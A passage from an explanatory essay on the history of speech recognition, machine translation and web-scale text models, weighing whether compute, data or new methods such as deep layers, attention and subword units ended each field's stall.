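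Gaussian mixtures had practical advantages too. Many ordinary computers can share the work of fitting them, each processing part of the recordings. Backpropagation is much harder to divide up because it changes the weights after every small batch of examples. A recogniser with Gaussian mixtures can also adapt to a new speaker by shifting its bell curves, and the standard technique for this did not work with networks. Robinson and colleagues attributed to the lack of adaptation much of the gap between their hybrid and the best systems in a 1998 evaluation, where the hybrid made some 30% more errors. Hinton, Deng and colleagues wrote in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that networks with one hidden layer improved too little on well-tuned Gaussian mixtures to challenge them, and that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of the time could cope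 with many layers and a lot of data.

### What scale could do in 1998

Ellis and Morgan (1999), two members of the Berkeley group that worked on this hybrid, tested in *Size matters* whether it would improve with a larger network and more training speech. Their network had one hidden layer, nine frames of input and 54 outputs. They trained all 16 combinations of four hidden-layer sizes (500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 units) and four amounts of broadcast news (9.25, 18.5, 37 and 74 hours). Increasing the network and the training speech together lowered the error over the whole range. They were still "surprised that such a simple system works as well as it does".

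*Broadcast News*, a set of slides by Ellis (1998), describes how the team's working model then grew. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

| Hidden units | Training speech | Training time | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37 hours | 4 days | 38.6% |
| 4,000 | 74 hours | 7 days | 35.3% |
| 8,000 | 142 hours | 21 days | 31.6% |

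The largest network was also trained on better labels, because the team had used its improved recognisers to relabel the phone in each frame. One earlier round of relabelling had lowered the smallest network's error by 0.8 points, so the better labels probably explain only a small part of the seven-point drop.

So researchers could see the benefit of scale in 1998, and an academic institute could demonstrate it, though only with special-purpose hardware. Scaling further was less attractive. Doubling both the network and the data again would have taken four times as many operations, or about three months on the same machines. The benefit was also smaller when the team combined the network with other models. Moving from 4,000 to 8,000 units reduced the combined system's error from 27.2% to 25.4%. Ellis and Morgan noted diminishing returns for their largest systems. They also found that, with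 limited training time, the best balance was about 25 frames of speech for each weight. At that ratio, the 32 million frames in 142 hours of speech suit a network of 1.3 million weights, and the largest network already had about 2.5 million.

### The revival

The change began with TIMIT, a small collection of recordings of read sentences that speech researchers had used since about 1990. In a 2009 workshop paper, *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used these recordings to test networks with up to eight hidden layers and a few thousand units in each. According to Deng and colleagues, the results were only slightly better than those of the best previous single system, which Microsoft had built without a neural network. But the two systems made very different errors, and this persuaded Microsoft's researchers to look further into networks.

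They moved on to spoken queries for the search engine Bing, and then to Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. There Seide and colleagues (2011) reduced the word error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%, a third fewer errors. The 2012 overview by Hinton and colleagues, written jointly by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, collects the results:

| Task | Training speech for the network | Gaussian mixtures | Deep network |
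|---|---|---|---|
| Bing voice search (share of sentences wrong) | 24 hours | 36.2% | 30.4% |
| Broadcast news | 50 hours | 18.8% | 17.5% |
| Switchboard | 309 hours | 27.4% | 18.5% |
| YouTube videos | 1,400 hours | 52.3% | 47.6% |
| Google voice input | 5,870 hours | 16.0% | 12.3% |

In the last row the Gaussian mixtures had far more training speech than the network, and still lost.

Most of these gains did not depend on new data. The 50 hours of news and much of the data Ellis and Morgan had used dated from 1996 and 1997, and the Switchboard calls were from the early 1990s.

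Compute had been a real obstacle, however. The Switchboard network had 45 million weights, and 309 hours of speech contain about 111 million frames. Training on all of them once takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ operations. The 21-day run at Berkeley made about 10¹⁵ weight updates, or some 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. That much training would have taken Berkeley's machines more than 100 days for a single pass through the data, and several passes are needed. In 2012 a GPU made this kind of training ten to a hundred times faster.

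Hinton and colleagues report a comparison that comes close to showing whether the old design would have won with the new machines. Its error rates are lower than those in the table above because it uses a different set of Switchboard test calls.

| Scoring component | Training speech | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixtures | 309 hours | 23.6% |
| Network with one hidden layer, single frame | 309 hours | 26.0% |
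| Network with one hidden layer, 11 frames | 309 hours | 22.4% |
| Network with seven hidden layers, 11 frames | 309 hours | 17.1% |
| Gaussian mixtures with speaker adaptation | 2,000 hours | 17.1% |

The two networks with 11 frames have the same number of weights, so the 5.3-point difference comes from arranging the weights in more layers. Even a network about 18 times the size of Berkeley's largest beat the Gaussian mixtures by only 1.2 points when it had one hidden layer. This is evidence against the sufficiency claim, even though the comparison favors the old design by including an improvement that Berkeley's network lacked.

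The improvement was in the network's outputs. A "t" sounds different in "stop" and "top", so Gaussian systems had long used separate, context-dependent states for a phone in different surroundings, several thousand in total. Berkeley's network had only 54 outputs, one per phonetic category. Robinson and colleagues had tried different numbers of states and concluded that networks work best with fewer states than Gaussian mixtures. The Microsoft researchers found the opposite on Bing queries, where context-dependent states were crucial. The earlier conclusion may have been right for the networks people could train in the 1990s, but it did not hold for larger ones. Switchboard had 9,304 states, and connecting 8,000 hidden units to that many outputs takes 74 million weights, about 30 times as many as Berkeley's entire network.

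### Pretraining

At first, the advance seemed to come from Hinton's layer-by-layer pretraining, which dates from 2006 and needs no transcripts. The first layer learns patterns in the sound frames, the second learns patterns in the first layer's outputs, and so on. Backpropagation then adjusts the whole network to predict the right states. If pretraining had been essential, the field would have been waiting for an idea, and more compute alone would not have helped before 2006.

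Pretraining was useful but not essential. On TIMIT, it lowered the phone error rate of a six-layer network from 23.4% to 22.4%. On Switchboard, the gain was less than one percentage point, and even smaller in networks with five or more hidden layers. In the Bing experiments, adding a moderate amount of untranscribed speech to the pretraining raised the share of correct sentences from 69.6% to 69.8%, while the same amount of transcribed speech raised it to 71.7%.

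By 2013, Deng and colleagues regarded pretraining as unnecessary when there is a great deal of labelled speech. In that case, it mainly gives the starting weights roughly the right size. The correction fades from layer to layer if the weights are too small, as it also does with the hyperbolic tangent, and grows if they are too large. If each layer doubles the correction, it is 128 times too strong after seven layers. Choosing the random starting weights carefully avoids both problems and takes almost no computation. Hinton later listed badly sized starting weights among the reasons backpropagation had disappointed in 1986.

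Pretraining, though celebrated, turned out to be unnecessary, which is a fair point in favor of the compute explanation. But the field still had to learn how to initialize a deep network and what outputs to give it, and pretraining gave people a reason to try. Hinton and colleagues credit its successes with renewing interest in deep networks for speech. Deng and colleagues recall that training was so slow, even on GPUs, that they could not run enough experiments to find out which parts of the method mattered, and that the original recipe rested on "a lot of intuitive guesses". Slow computers therefore also delayed the discovery that pretraining was optional.

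### How much speech would have been enough?

During the stall, many researchers asked for more recordings, arguing that "there's no data like more data". To estimate what more data would achieve, Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used published error rates for a broadcast news recogniser trained on different amounts of speech. He found that the error rate fell by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in hours of speech.

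The error fell from 20.7% with 33 hours of human-transcribed training speech to 18.0% with 123 hours, or about 4.7 points for each tenfold increase. At this rate, reaching zero error would take 3.8 more tenfold increases, or about 800,000 hours in total. Moore estimated from this set of experiments that an error close to zero would take 600,000 to 800,000 hours. The estimate from an older set was 3 to 10 million hours.

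These figures are for almost perfect transcription, which is better than people manage. Moore cites a 1997 comparison in which human listeners made about a tenth as many errors as machines. On the same line, reaching an error rate of 1.8% would take roughly 330,000 hours of speech. By Moore's rough estimate, a ten-year-old has heard about 10,000 hours and an 80-year-old about 150,000. With 10,000 hours, the recognisers of 2003 would still have got 10 to 20% of the words wrong. Moore concluded that the field needed methods that would make the line steeper, not just more recordings.

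In 2011, a deep network trained on 309 hours of speech did about as well on Switchboard as Gaussian mixtures trained on 2,000 hours, so the new method needed less than a sixth of the speech to reach similar accuracy.

Training sets later reached or exceeded Moore's range, and no speech laboratory could have collected that much speech in 2003. OpenAI trained Whisper, a recogniser it released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of recordings and transcripts from the web, about two thirds of them in English. In 2025 Alibaba reported training the audio component of its Qwen3-Omni model on 20 million hours of audio, mostly with transcripts that other programs had produced.

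It is tempting to conclude that Moore's line was right and that the old recognisers only needed 680,000 hours. But Whisper is a Transformer, a network design from 2017, so its success says little about what Gaussian mixtures would have done with the same recordings. Nor did Whisper follow a straight line. When OpenAI increased the training speech from 54,000 hours to the full 680,000, the average error on English tests fell only from 10.9% to 9.9%. Moore's slope would have predicted a drop of about five points. (The tests differ from his, so the error rates themselves are not comparable.)

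Some good recognisers also need much less speech. Nvidia's Parakeet was trained on about 120,000 hours, and a new version led a public ranking of English recognisers when it appeared in May 2025. That is a fifth of Moore's lowest figure for training hours, though still twelve times what he thought a ten-year-old had heard.

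## Why was neural machine translation dropped in the 1990s and revived in 2014?

Machine translation stalled twice. In the 1940s Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested that computers could translate using statistics, but nobody built such a system until about 1988. In 1997 two Spanish groups trained neural networks to translate, with designs much like those that succeeded in 2014, but other researchers did not pursue the approach for 17 years.

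### From code-breaking to IBM's equation

Weaver (1947) wrote to the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a Russian article is "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". According to Schwartz's *The History and Promise of Machine Translation*, Weaver proposed in a 1949 memorandum that a computer could tell whether an ambiguous word such as "fast" meant rapid or motionless by looking at a few words on either side.

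The memorandum started the field, but almost nobody followed its advice on statistics, and researchers wrote dictionaries and grammar rules by hand. By 1958 the field had 200 to 250 full-time researchers worldwide and was spending about $3 million a year. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, found the output so poor that people could use it only after editing. US federal funding then almost disappeared for twenty years.

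Researchers had already set statistics aside while money was plentiful, so the funding cut does not explain the neglect. Hutchins (1999) writes that they very soon saw a fallacy in Weaver's comparison of translation with code-breaking. Georges Mounin's detailed critique in 1964 seemed to settle the matter, and the field still considered it definitive well into the 1980s.

The objection turned out to be wrong, but accepting Weaver's idea would not have helped much at the time. Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM, who eventually made it work, wrote in 1993 that on the computers of Weaver's day any such approach was "doomed to computational starvation". There was also very little machine-readable text to collect statistics from.

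Brown's group came from speech recognition. There, a program searches for the words that best explain a sound, and the group treated a French sentence in the same way, as English that had passed through a noisy channel. To translate a French sentence *f*, the program chooses the English sentence *e* that maximises

P(e) × P(f | e).

This is Bayes' rule without the division by P(f), which is the same for every candidate. P(e) comes from a language model and measures how likely e is as an English sentence. P(f | e) comes from a translation model and measures how likely the French sentence f is as a translation of e.

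Take "J'ai faim" and two candidates, with invented numbers:

| Candidate | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I have hunger" | 1 in a million | 0.4 | 0.4 in a million |
| "I am hungry" | 20 in a million | 0.1 | 2 in a million |

The translation model gives a higher score to the literal version, but "I am hungry" scores five times as high overall because English speakers say it. Splitting the problem this way also saves data, because only the translation model needs parallel text, while the language model can learn from any English.

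IBM's parallel text was the Hansard, the daily record of debates in the Canadian parliament, which the government published in English and French. Nobody had marked which French word matched which English one, so the program had to work that out. Suppose the whole record consists of two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". The program starts by assigning every match the same probability. "The" appears with "la" twice and with "maison" and "fleur" once each, so after one pass "the" produces "la" with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/4. "La" and "maison" are still equally likely translations of "house".

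On the second pass, the program credits two thirds of "maison" to "house", because "house" has a 1/2 probability of producing "maison" and "the" has only 1/4. The probability for "house" then rises to 4/7, and further passes bring it close to 1. Mitchell recounts in *Whether Something Works* that the program learned from the real Hansard that "starred" corresponds to the four words "marquées de un astérisque".

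Even so, IBM did not rely on text alone. By 1992 its program also rearranged sentences to make French and English more alike, for example by undoing the inverted word order of questions. The team kept any such step that improved the output.

Around 2000, other groups extended the method from single words to short sequences of words, such as German "spaß am" for "fun with the". This phrase-based translation became the dominant method in the 2000s. Moses, a free program for it, later served as the baseline for neural translation systems.

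### Where the later parallel text came from

After the Hansard, the main sources of translated text were other institutions that translate for their own purposes, and then the web. In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) list the text available for English and French: 61 million words from the European Parliament, 421 million from the United Nations, 5.5 million from news commentary, and 90 million and 780 million from two web collections. The web supplied almost two thirds of the 1.36 billion words.

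But a useful amount of translated text existed much earlier. Brown and colleagues trained their 1993 models on about 1.8 million sentence pairs from the Hansard, or around 30 million English words. Four years later, one of the two Spanish groups trained its networks on no more than 3,000 pairs.

### The networks of 1997

In *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation*, Forcada and Ñeco (1997) built a network that turned an input string into a single list of numbers and then produced the output string from that list. Researchers now call the two halves an encoder and a decoder. The network learned simple translation tasks.

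Castano and Casacuberta (1997) described the other network in *A connectionist approach to machine translation*. It was a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one word at a time and feeds the values of its hidden units back in at the next step, so earlier words can influence later ones. Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal (1997) tested it in *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* on sentences about shapes, such as one describing a square and a circle that touch two other shapes. The vocabulary in each language was about 30 words. The smallest network had 60 hidden units and 17,160 connections, and the largest had 140 hidden units and 80,360 connections.

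On these sentences, the networks needed less data than a rival method that learns a diagram of states and word-by-word transitions. After training on 500 Spanish–English pairs, the network translated 86.7% of new sentences perfectly, against 18.9% for the best version of the rival method. With 1,500 pairs, the scores were 97.9% and 58.7%. The rival method needed about 5,000 pairs to do as well as the network did with 500, but it trained in minutes, while the network took days or even weeks.

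Koehn (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation*, a draft textbook chapter that he later updated, finds both designs strikingly similar to modern ones. He writes that nobody trained them on enough data to get reasonable results beyond toy examples, and that the computation needed far exceeded the resources of the time. Forcada and Ñeco's network resembles modern ones more closely than Castaño's does, because Castaño's had no separate encoder and decoder and began producing the translation before it had received the whole sentence. The later designs did not descend from either network. Forcada (2017), in *Making sense of neural machine translation*, calls modern encoder–decoders only "coincidentally similar" to his own.

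Compute was the more serious of the two shortages Koehn names, since the Hansard was available as training data. But the Hansard's vocabulary was an obstacle. Castaño's network had one output unit for each word, and IBM's French vocabulary had about 58,000 words. Connecting 60 hidden units to that many outputs would take about 3.5 million connections, 200 times as many as Castaño's entire network had. In *Distributed representation of vocabularies in the RECONTRA neural translator*, Casañ and Castaño (1999) recognized this problem and began to represent each word as a pattern over several units, which is roughly what later systems do.

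### What Sutskever's group built in 2014

Sutskever, by then at Google, published the network that revived interest in neural machine translation with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Like Forcada and Ñeco's network, it turns the whole sentence into one list of numbers and generates the translation from that list. Both steps use LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, the same year as the two Spanish designs.

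The LSTM solves a problem with long sequences. In an ordinary recurrent network, the correction fades with every word that backpropagation goes back, just as it fades from layer to layer in a deep network, so the network cannot learn that a word 20 places earlier mattered. An LSTM has a separate memory, which it updates by addition:

new memory = forget gate × old memory + input gate × new content.

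The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each word. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 82% of the memory remains after 20 words. A third gate controls how much of the memory affects the output. Costa-jussà (2018), in *From Feature to Paradigm*, describes these gates as the solution to the vanishing corrections of ordinary recurrent networks.

In September 2014, the same month as Sutskever's group, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal published a network with attention, a mechanism that lets the decoder use every word of the input directly. Part by part, the systems compare as follows:

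| Part | Castaño and colleagues, 1997 | Sutskever and colleagues, 2014 | Bahdanau and colleagues, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling the input | One network takes in words and produces words at the same time | An encoder condenses the sentence into one list of numbers | Two encoders, one for each direction, keep a list for every word |
| Memory | Hidden units copied back at each step | LSTM | Gated units, a simpler relative of the LSTM |
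| Producing the output | One word per step | A decoder starts from the encoder's list | A decoder uses attention at every word |
| Representing a word | One unit per word | 1,000 learned numbers | 620 learned numbers |
| Vocabulary | About 30 words | 160,000 input and 80,000 output words | 30,000 words in each language |
| Training text | 500 to 3,000 sentence pairs | 12 million sentence pairs | 348 million words from the same sources |

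The difference in compute was even larger than the difference in text. The smallest network of 1997 was trained on 500 sentence pairs, going through them 1,000 to 3,000 times. At about 15 words a sentence, that is one or two trillion operations. One of Sutskever's networks took about ten days to train on eight GPUs, or very roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, at least a million times as many. If Castaño's computer took three days to train the 1997 network, it would have taken on the order of ten thousand years to train Sutskever's.

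The BLEU score rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human translation. Five of Sutskever's networks together scored 34.8 on English-to-French translation, against 33.3 for a standard phrase-based system. The best system on that test scored 37.0.

This result comes closer to supporting the sufficiency claim than anything in image or speech recognition, because the main parts of the system had all been published by 1997. The method was not entirely old, though, since nobody in 1997 had put an LSTM into an encoder–decoder. Sutskever's group also found that giving the encoder the input sentence backwards raised a single network's score from about 26 to 30.6 with no extra compute. This probably helped because it put the first words of the input closer to the first words of the output. Without it, the networks might well have lost to the phrase-based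 system.

### Why long sentences needed attention

Few laboratories could train a network of that size, and smaller ones did badly. The encoder–decoder that Cho and colleagues trained for about 110 hours scored 13.9, compared with 33.3 for Moses. On sentences of 10 to 20 words the gap was narrower, 21.0 against 32.0. On long sentences, the output often strayed from the meaning of the input. For example, the network translated a sentence about balancing access to licensed marijuana against bans on selling it near schools into a French sentence about the rights of the child within a blood-collection company.

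Cho and colleagues suspected that the network lost some of the content of long sentences because it encoded every sentence as a list of numbers of the same length. A 50-word sentence had to fit into the same 1,000 numbers as a five-word sentence.

Attention removes this limit. The encoder keeps a list of numbers for every input word, and the decoder scores each word's relevance before it produces the next word of the translation. Suppose a network translating "My flight is delayed" into Spanish has produced "Mi" and now gives the four English words scores of 1, 4, 1 and 0. It raises the number *e* (about 2.72) to the power of each score, which gives 2.7, 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and divides each result by their total, 61. "Flight" gets a share of 89%. The decoder receives an average of the four lists, weighted by these shares, which is mostly the list for "flight", and produces "vuelo". The scores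 are computed with a small set of additional weights, which backpropagation trains along with the rest of the network.

Bahdanau and colleagues compared networks with and without attention, using the same text, the same number of hidden units and about five days of training for each. Attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, a network with attention scored 21.5, higher than a network without attention trained on sentences of up to 50 words. On test sentences containing only words in the networks' vocabulary, the network with attention scored 34.2, close to Moses's 35.6.

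A network could handle long sentences without attention if it was large enough. Sutskever's much larger network handled them far better than the small ones did, as Cho explained in a post for NVIDIA's developer blog. But a larger network needs more computation and memory than one graphics card offers, so in this case a new idea, attention, replaced a good deal of hardware.

Researchers could have written down attention in 1997. IBM's models already estimated which input word each output word came from, though in a separate calculation outside any network. But the people training neural translators then had little reason to look for attention. Castaño's network got 98% of its sentences about shapes exactly right without it. The weakness of working without it appeared only when researchers could train on real sentences with large vocabularies, so the lack of compute also kept them from seeing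 that they needed attention.

### From rare words to the Transformer

From 2006, Holger Schwenk and others used neural networks as language models inside statistical translation systems and got large improvements. Koehn says other groups were slow to adopt this, mainly because of the computation it required, and that many had neither GPUs nor the experience to use them.

The purely neural translators of 2014 handled rare words poorly. Cho's network had a vocabulary of the 30,000 most frequent words in each language and replaced all others with a marker for "unknown". Its translations scored 23.5 on sentences without unknown words and 13.9 on the full test set. A larger vocabulary required more computation, because the network calculates a score for every word in its vocabulary each time it produces one.

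Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch in Edinburgh solved this with subword units. Their program starts with single letters, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in the training text into a new unit, and repeats this tens of thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single units while rare ones stay in pieces, so a network that has never encountered "unfollowed" can still process it as "un", "follow" and "ed". They took the merging procedure from a 1994 data compression method.

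The same group also used text that was available in only one language. To train an English-to-German translator, they had another network translate ordinary German text into English and added the resulting pairs to the training data. The English side contained mistakes, but the German side, which the translator had to learn to produce, was genuine. Researchers call this back-translation.

These refinements had a quick effect. Sennrich (2016), in *Neural Machine Translation*, shows scores on one English–German test for the systems his university entered in an annual contest, adding Montreal's neural system for 2015:

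| Method | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase-based | 20.3 | 20.9 | 20.8 | 21.5 |
| Statistical with grammar | 19.4 | 20.2 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| Neural | | | 18.9 | 24.7 |

Neural translation gained almost six points in a year, while the phrase-based system gained little more than one in three years. GPUs improved far too little between 2015 and 2016 to explain this. According to Koehn, that contest had one purely neural entry in 2015. In 2016 a neural system won for almost every language pair, and in 2017 nearly all entries were neural.

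In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the Transformer, which relies on attention instead of recurrence. It updates each word's list of numbers by attending to all the other words in the sentence, and the decoder does the same with the words it has already produced. An LSTM has to finish one word before it can start the next, but during training a Transformer can process all positions in a sentence at once on a GPU. In June of that year, Forcada noted that it seemed to match the older designs with a fraction of the compute. The design was new, but it grew out of attention in translation networks, and its designers tested it on translation.

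### How much parallel text did neural networks need?

The sentences about shapes had suggested that neural networks need fewer examples than other methods. Real translation seemed to show the opposite. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained English–Spanish systems on 11 amounts of text, starting with about a thousandth of what they had and doubling it each time. They compared a neural system with two phrase-based ones. One phrase-based system learned only from the same parallel text, and the other had a language model trained on a large amount of additional Spanish. Six of the 11 sizes show the pattern in the BLEU scores:

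| English words of parallel text | Neural | Phrase-based | Phrase-based with extra Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 1.6 | 16.4 | 21.8 |
| 3 million | 14.7 | 21.2 | 26.2 |
| 24 million | 25.7 | 24.7 | 28.6 |
| 96 million | 29.2 | 26.9 | 29.6 |
| 193 million | 30.3 | 27.8 | 30.1 |
| 386 million | 31.1 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

When trained on the least text, the neural system produced fluent Spanish unrelated to the input. It translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election as a phrase about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination.

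The network overtook the plain phrase-based system at about 24 million words, but it needed more than 100 million to overtake the one with extra Spanish text. IBM's 1993 Hansard text had around 30 million words, just above the lower threshold. If English–French behaves like English–Spanish, a 2017 network trained on IBM's data would have roughly matched a phrase-based system trained on the same data. This is another reason to think that a shortage of parallel text did not hold up neural translation in the 1990s.

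In *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Sennrich and Zhang (2019) replied that even the lower threshold was mostly due to settings. Koehn and Knowles had used the same kind of network for 0.4 million words as for 386 million, with settings that suit large collections. Sennrich and Zhang trained German–English systems on as little as 100,000 words and adapted the settings to the smaller amount of text. They changed the weights after smaller batches, applied much more dropout, and used fewer subword units so that each one occurred more often.

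Their network scored zero with the original settings and 100,000 words. According to *Issue #115*, an article from the translation company RWS, improvements that had become common since 2017 raised scores by six to seven points on both this small set and a set of 3.2 million words. With all the adaptations, the network reached 16.6 on the small set, slightly above the phrase-based system's 15.9.

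Better settings lowered the amount of data at which networks beat phrase-based systems from tens of millions of words to about a hundred thousand. Translation at that size was still poor, with a score of 16, and Sennrich and Zhang's phrase-based system lacked the large additional language model that made Koehn and Knowles's stronger system so hard to beat. Still, much of the apparent need for data came from not knowing how to train on small amounts of it. *Exploring Benefits of Transfer Learning in Neural Machine Translation* accepts this reply but still counts a language pair with under a million sentence pairs as short of data.

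### Parallel text in the age of large language models

The best translation systems are now general language models. In *20 Years of WMT*, a talk on the history of the annual translation contest, Koehn (2025) says that they appeared in the contest as an alternative in 2023 and that essentially all entries now use them. These models learn mostly from text in one language at a time, so they need far less deliberately collected parallel text.

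In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation* (2023), Haoran Xu and colleagues took Llama 2, a language model that had learned mainly from English, and trained it further on ordinary text in English and five other languages. They then trained it on only 58,000 translated examples across all the languages, about a thirtieth of what IBM had used for one language pair. The resulting model beat a dedicated translation network that had several times as many weights and had learned from far more parallel text.

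However, some parallel text gets into the training data of such models by accident, because web pages often contain translations. Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster searched the training text of PaLM, a 2022 Google language model, and found more than 30 million translated pairs in at least 44 languages. Koehn also says that language models never learned to translate without examples, and "definitely not now", when developers deliberately include translation in the training. A few tens of thousands of chosen examples can be enough to bring out a model's ability to translate, but the companies behind the leading models of 2025 and 2026 do not publish how much parallel text they use, so outsiders don't know how many translations those models have learned from in total.

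## Did web-scale text by itself solve language problems?

Today's language models train mainly on ordinary text, which nobody has to translate, transcribe or label. Google had already collected a trillion words of it by 2006, six years before AlexNet, and researchers spent the next decade applying simple methods to such collections. Their results are the closest thing in any of these fields to a direct test of the claim that enough data was sufficient by itself.

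### From a million words to a billion

Two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill, had already tried a smaller version of the test in *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem* (2001). In their task, a program has to restore a word removed from a sentence, choosing from a set that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "weather" and "whether". Any well-edited text supplies the correct answers, so nobody has to label examples by hand, yet every earlier paper on the task had used less than a million words of training text. Even at a regular workshop on "very large corpora" (collections of text for training or testing), the average size of the training collections had not grown between 1995 and 2000.

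Banko and Brill first trained winnow, the best method known for the task, on growing portions of a standard million-word corpus. Accuracy seemed to level off as they approached the full corpus, as it had in earlier studies of programs that analyse grammar, so more text did not seem likely to help much.

They then assembled a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, and trained five learning methods on this text. All five used the same information about neighbouring words, with no tuning. On ten sets of confusable words, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in text, up to a billion words. The worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best method trained on one million.

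One of the five methods did little more than count. To fill the gap in "ask him ___ she left", it looked for cases in the training text where "whether" or "weather" came between "him" and "she", and picked the more frequent word. If there were none, it tried matching only the word before the gap, then only the word after it. If those failed too, it picked whichever of the two words was more common overall. Trained on 10 million words, this method beat all the others trained on one million.

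One method was among the best at a million words and the worst at a billion, while the method that was worst at a million improved a great deal. This counts against the conclusion that methods don't matter. Lin and Dyer (2010), in *Data-Intensive Text Processing with MapReduce*, a textbook on computing with large datasets, describe the differences between the methods as basically disappearing at scale. But a researcher still had to choose a method, and a comparison on a million words would have been a poor guide. Compute also limited the choice, since one of the five methods could not run on more than 100 million words.

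Banko and Brill also sorted a sample of the mistakes that winnow made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the sentence contained a helpful word that had been missing from the training text, so more text might fix the problem. In 42%, the neighbouring words did not determine the right choice, and the method would have needed information about grammar or meaning that it did not use. The remaining 1% were errors in the newspaper. So even unlimited text would have left about four in ten of these mistakes uncorrected without a change in the kind of information the program used.

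For most language tasks, raw text does not include the correct answers, so people have to add them. Banko and Brill estimated that checking the part-of-speech tag of every word in a billion-word corpus would take 1.5 million hours and cost $15 million. The cost would fall to $2 million if a program could direct people to exactly the tags that were wrong, and to $200,000 if each correction also fixed nine similar errors.

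### Words that come in bursts

Banko and Brill suggested that the field should put more effort into enlarging its corpora than comparing methods on small ones. A year later, in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* (2002), Curran and Osborne checked this advice on a very simple statistic, the frequency of a single word. They combined three collections of newspaper and newswire text into a corpus of 1.145 billion words, calculated each word's frequency after every 5 million words, and compared it with the frequency in the whole corpus.

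For very common words such as "the" and "in", 5 million words were enough to come within about 10% of the final figure. Early estimates for ordinary but less frequent words, such as "speculation", were up to almost 50% too low, and many of these words needed about 800 million words of text to reach the same accuracy. Estimates for some words never settled. Although "tightness" occurs 2,652 times in the collection, it was very rare for a long stretch and then suddenly became common. "Cricket" had two periods of frequent use and otherwise hardly appeared.

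This happens because words come in bursts. The standard statistics assume that each word is drawn independently from the same distribution, but a newspaper that mentions shelling once will probably mention it again in the next paragraph and in the next week's issues. Adding more text does not correct that assumption, and Curran and Osborne concluded that large corpora call for more work on sophisticated models, "and not less".

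Curran and Osborne's experiment is consistent with Banko and Brill's measurements. A program that chooses between "weather" and "whether" uses the words on either side, while Curran and Osborne estimated frequencies without any context, which is where bursts cause the largest errors. They showed that the value of another billion words depends on how the model uses them. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) still lists bursts among the problems of counting words in web text. Google's researchers found a related problem in search queries. Chelba (2017), in *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data*, reports that a model trained only on the most recent months of queries predicted new queries better than one trained on a longer period.

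### The argument for simple models

Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in a 2009 essay that human language can't be described with short equations, as physics can, because people invent words, bend rules and make mistakes. A model of language therefore has to be large and include many specific details. In their experience at Google, simple models with a lot of data did better than elaborate models with less, and counts of specific phrases did better than attempts to discover general rules. They advised keeping rare phrases, which together make up much of what people write.

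One example in "The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" exactly fits the claim that more data is enough by itself. James Hays and Alexei Efros had written a program that fills a hole in a photograph with a matching piece of another photograph. The results were poor when the program had thousands of photographs to choose from, but the same algorithm worked well with millions.

Lin and Dyer describe how researchers in the late 1990s tried to answer questions such as "Who shot Abraham Lincoln?" by analysing grammar and meaning. Around 2001, several groups found that a program could instead search the web for "shot Abraham Lincoln" and tally the words that came just before it. This works surprisingly well because a large enough web contains almost any common fact stated in the obvious way. It fails when no page states the answer that way, for instance when the answer requires combining facts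 from two pages.

Lin and Dyer also ask why nobody combined sophisticated models with lots of data, and answer that such models took too much computation to scale. The choice between data and models was therefore partly a consequence of what computers cost, though the debate of those years treated it as a matter of principle. A laboratory that could afford only one was often right to choose data, but that doesn't show what would work best once it could afford both.

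### Two trillion words

Google ran the hardest test of the case for data, using n-gram models. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and an n-gram model counts these sequences in its training text to predict the next word from the n − 1 words before it. If "a cup of" occurs 1,000 times in the training text and "tea" follows it 300 times, the model gives "tea" a probability of 0.3. Speech recognisers and IBM's translation system used n-gram language models.

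Longer word sequences give better predictions, but even a very large collection of text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible five-word sequences. Two trillion words of text contain at most two trillion of them, or one in about 150 billion. In the 2006 blog post *using google as language model*, Deniz Yuret did the same calculation for a vocabulary of 100,000 words and got 10 billion possible pairs and 10¹⁵ possible triples.

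This arithmetic overstates the difficulty somewhat, because most of those sequences are gibberish that nobody will write. A fairer measure is the share of sequences in new text that also occur in the training text. For a model trained on 230 billion words of Google queries, Chelba reports 97% for three-word sequences and 77% for five-word ones, so almost a quarter of the five-word sequences were missing from the model. The figures would be lower for ordinary prose, because queries are short and people repeat them.

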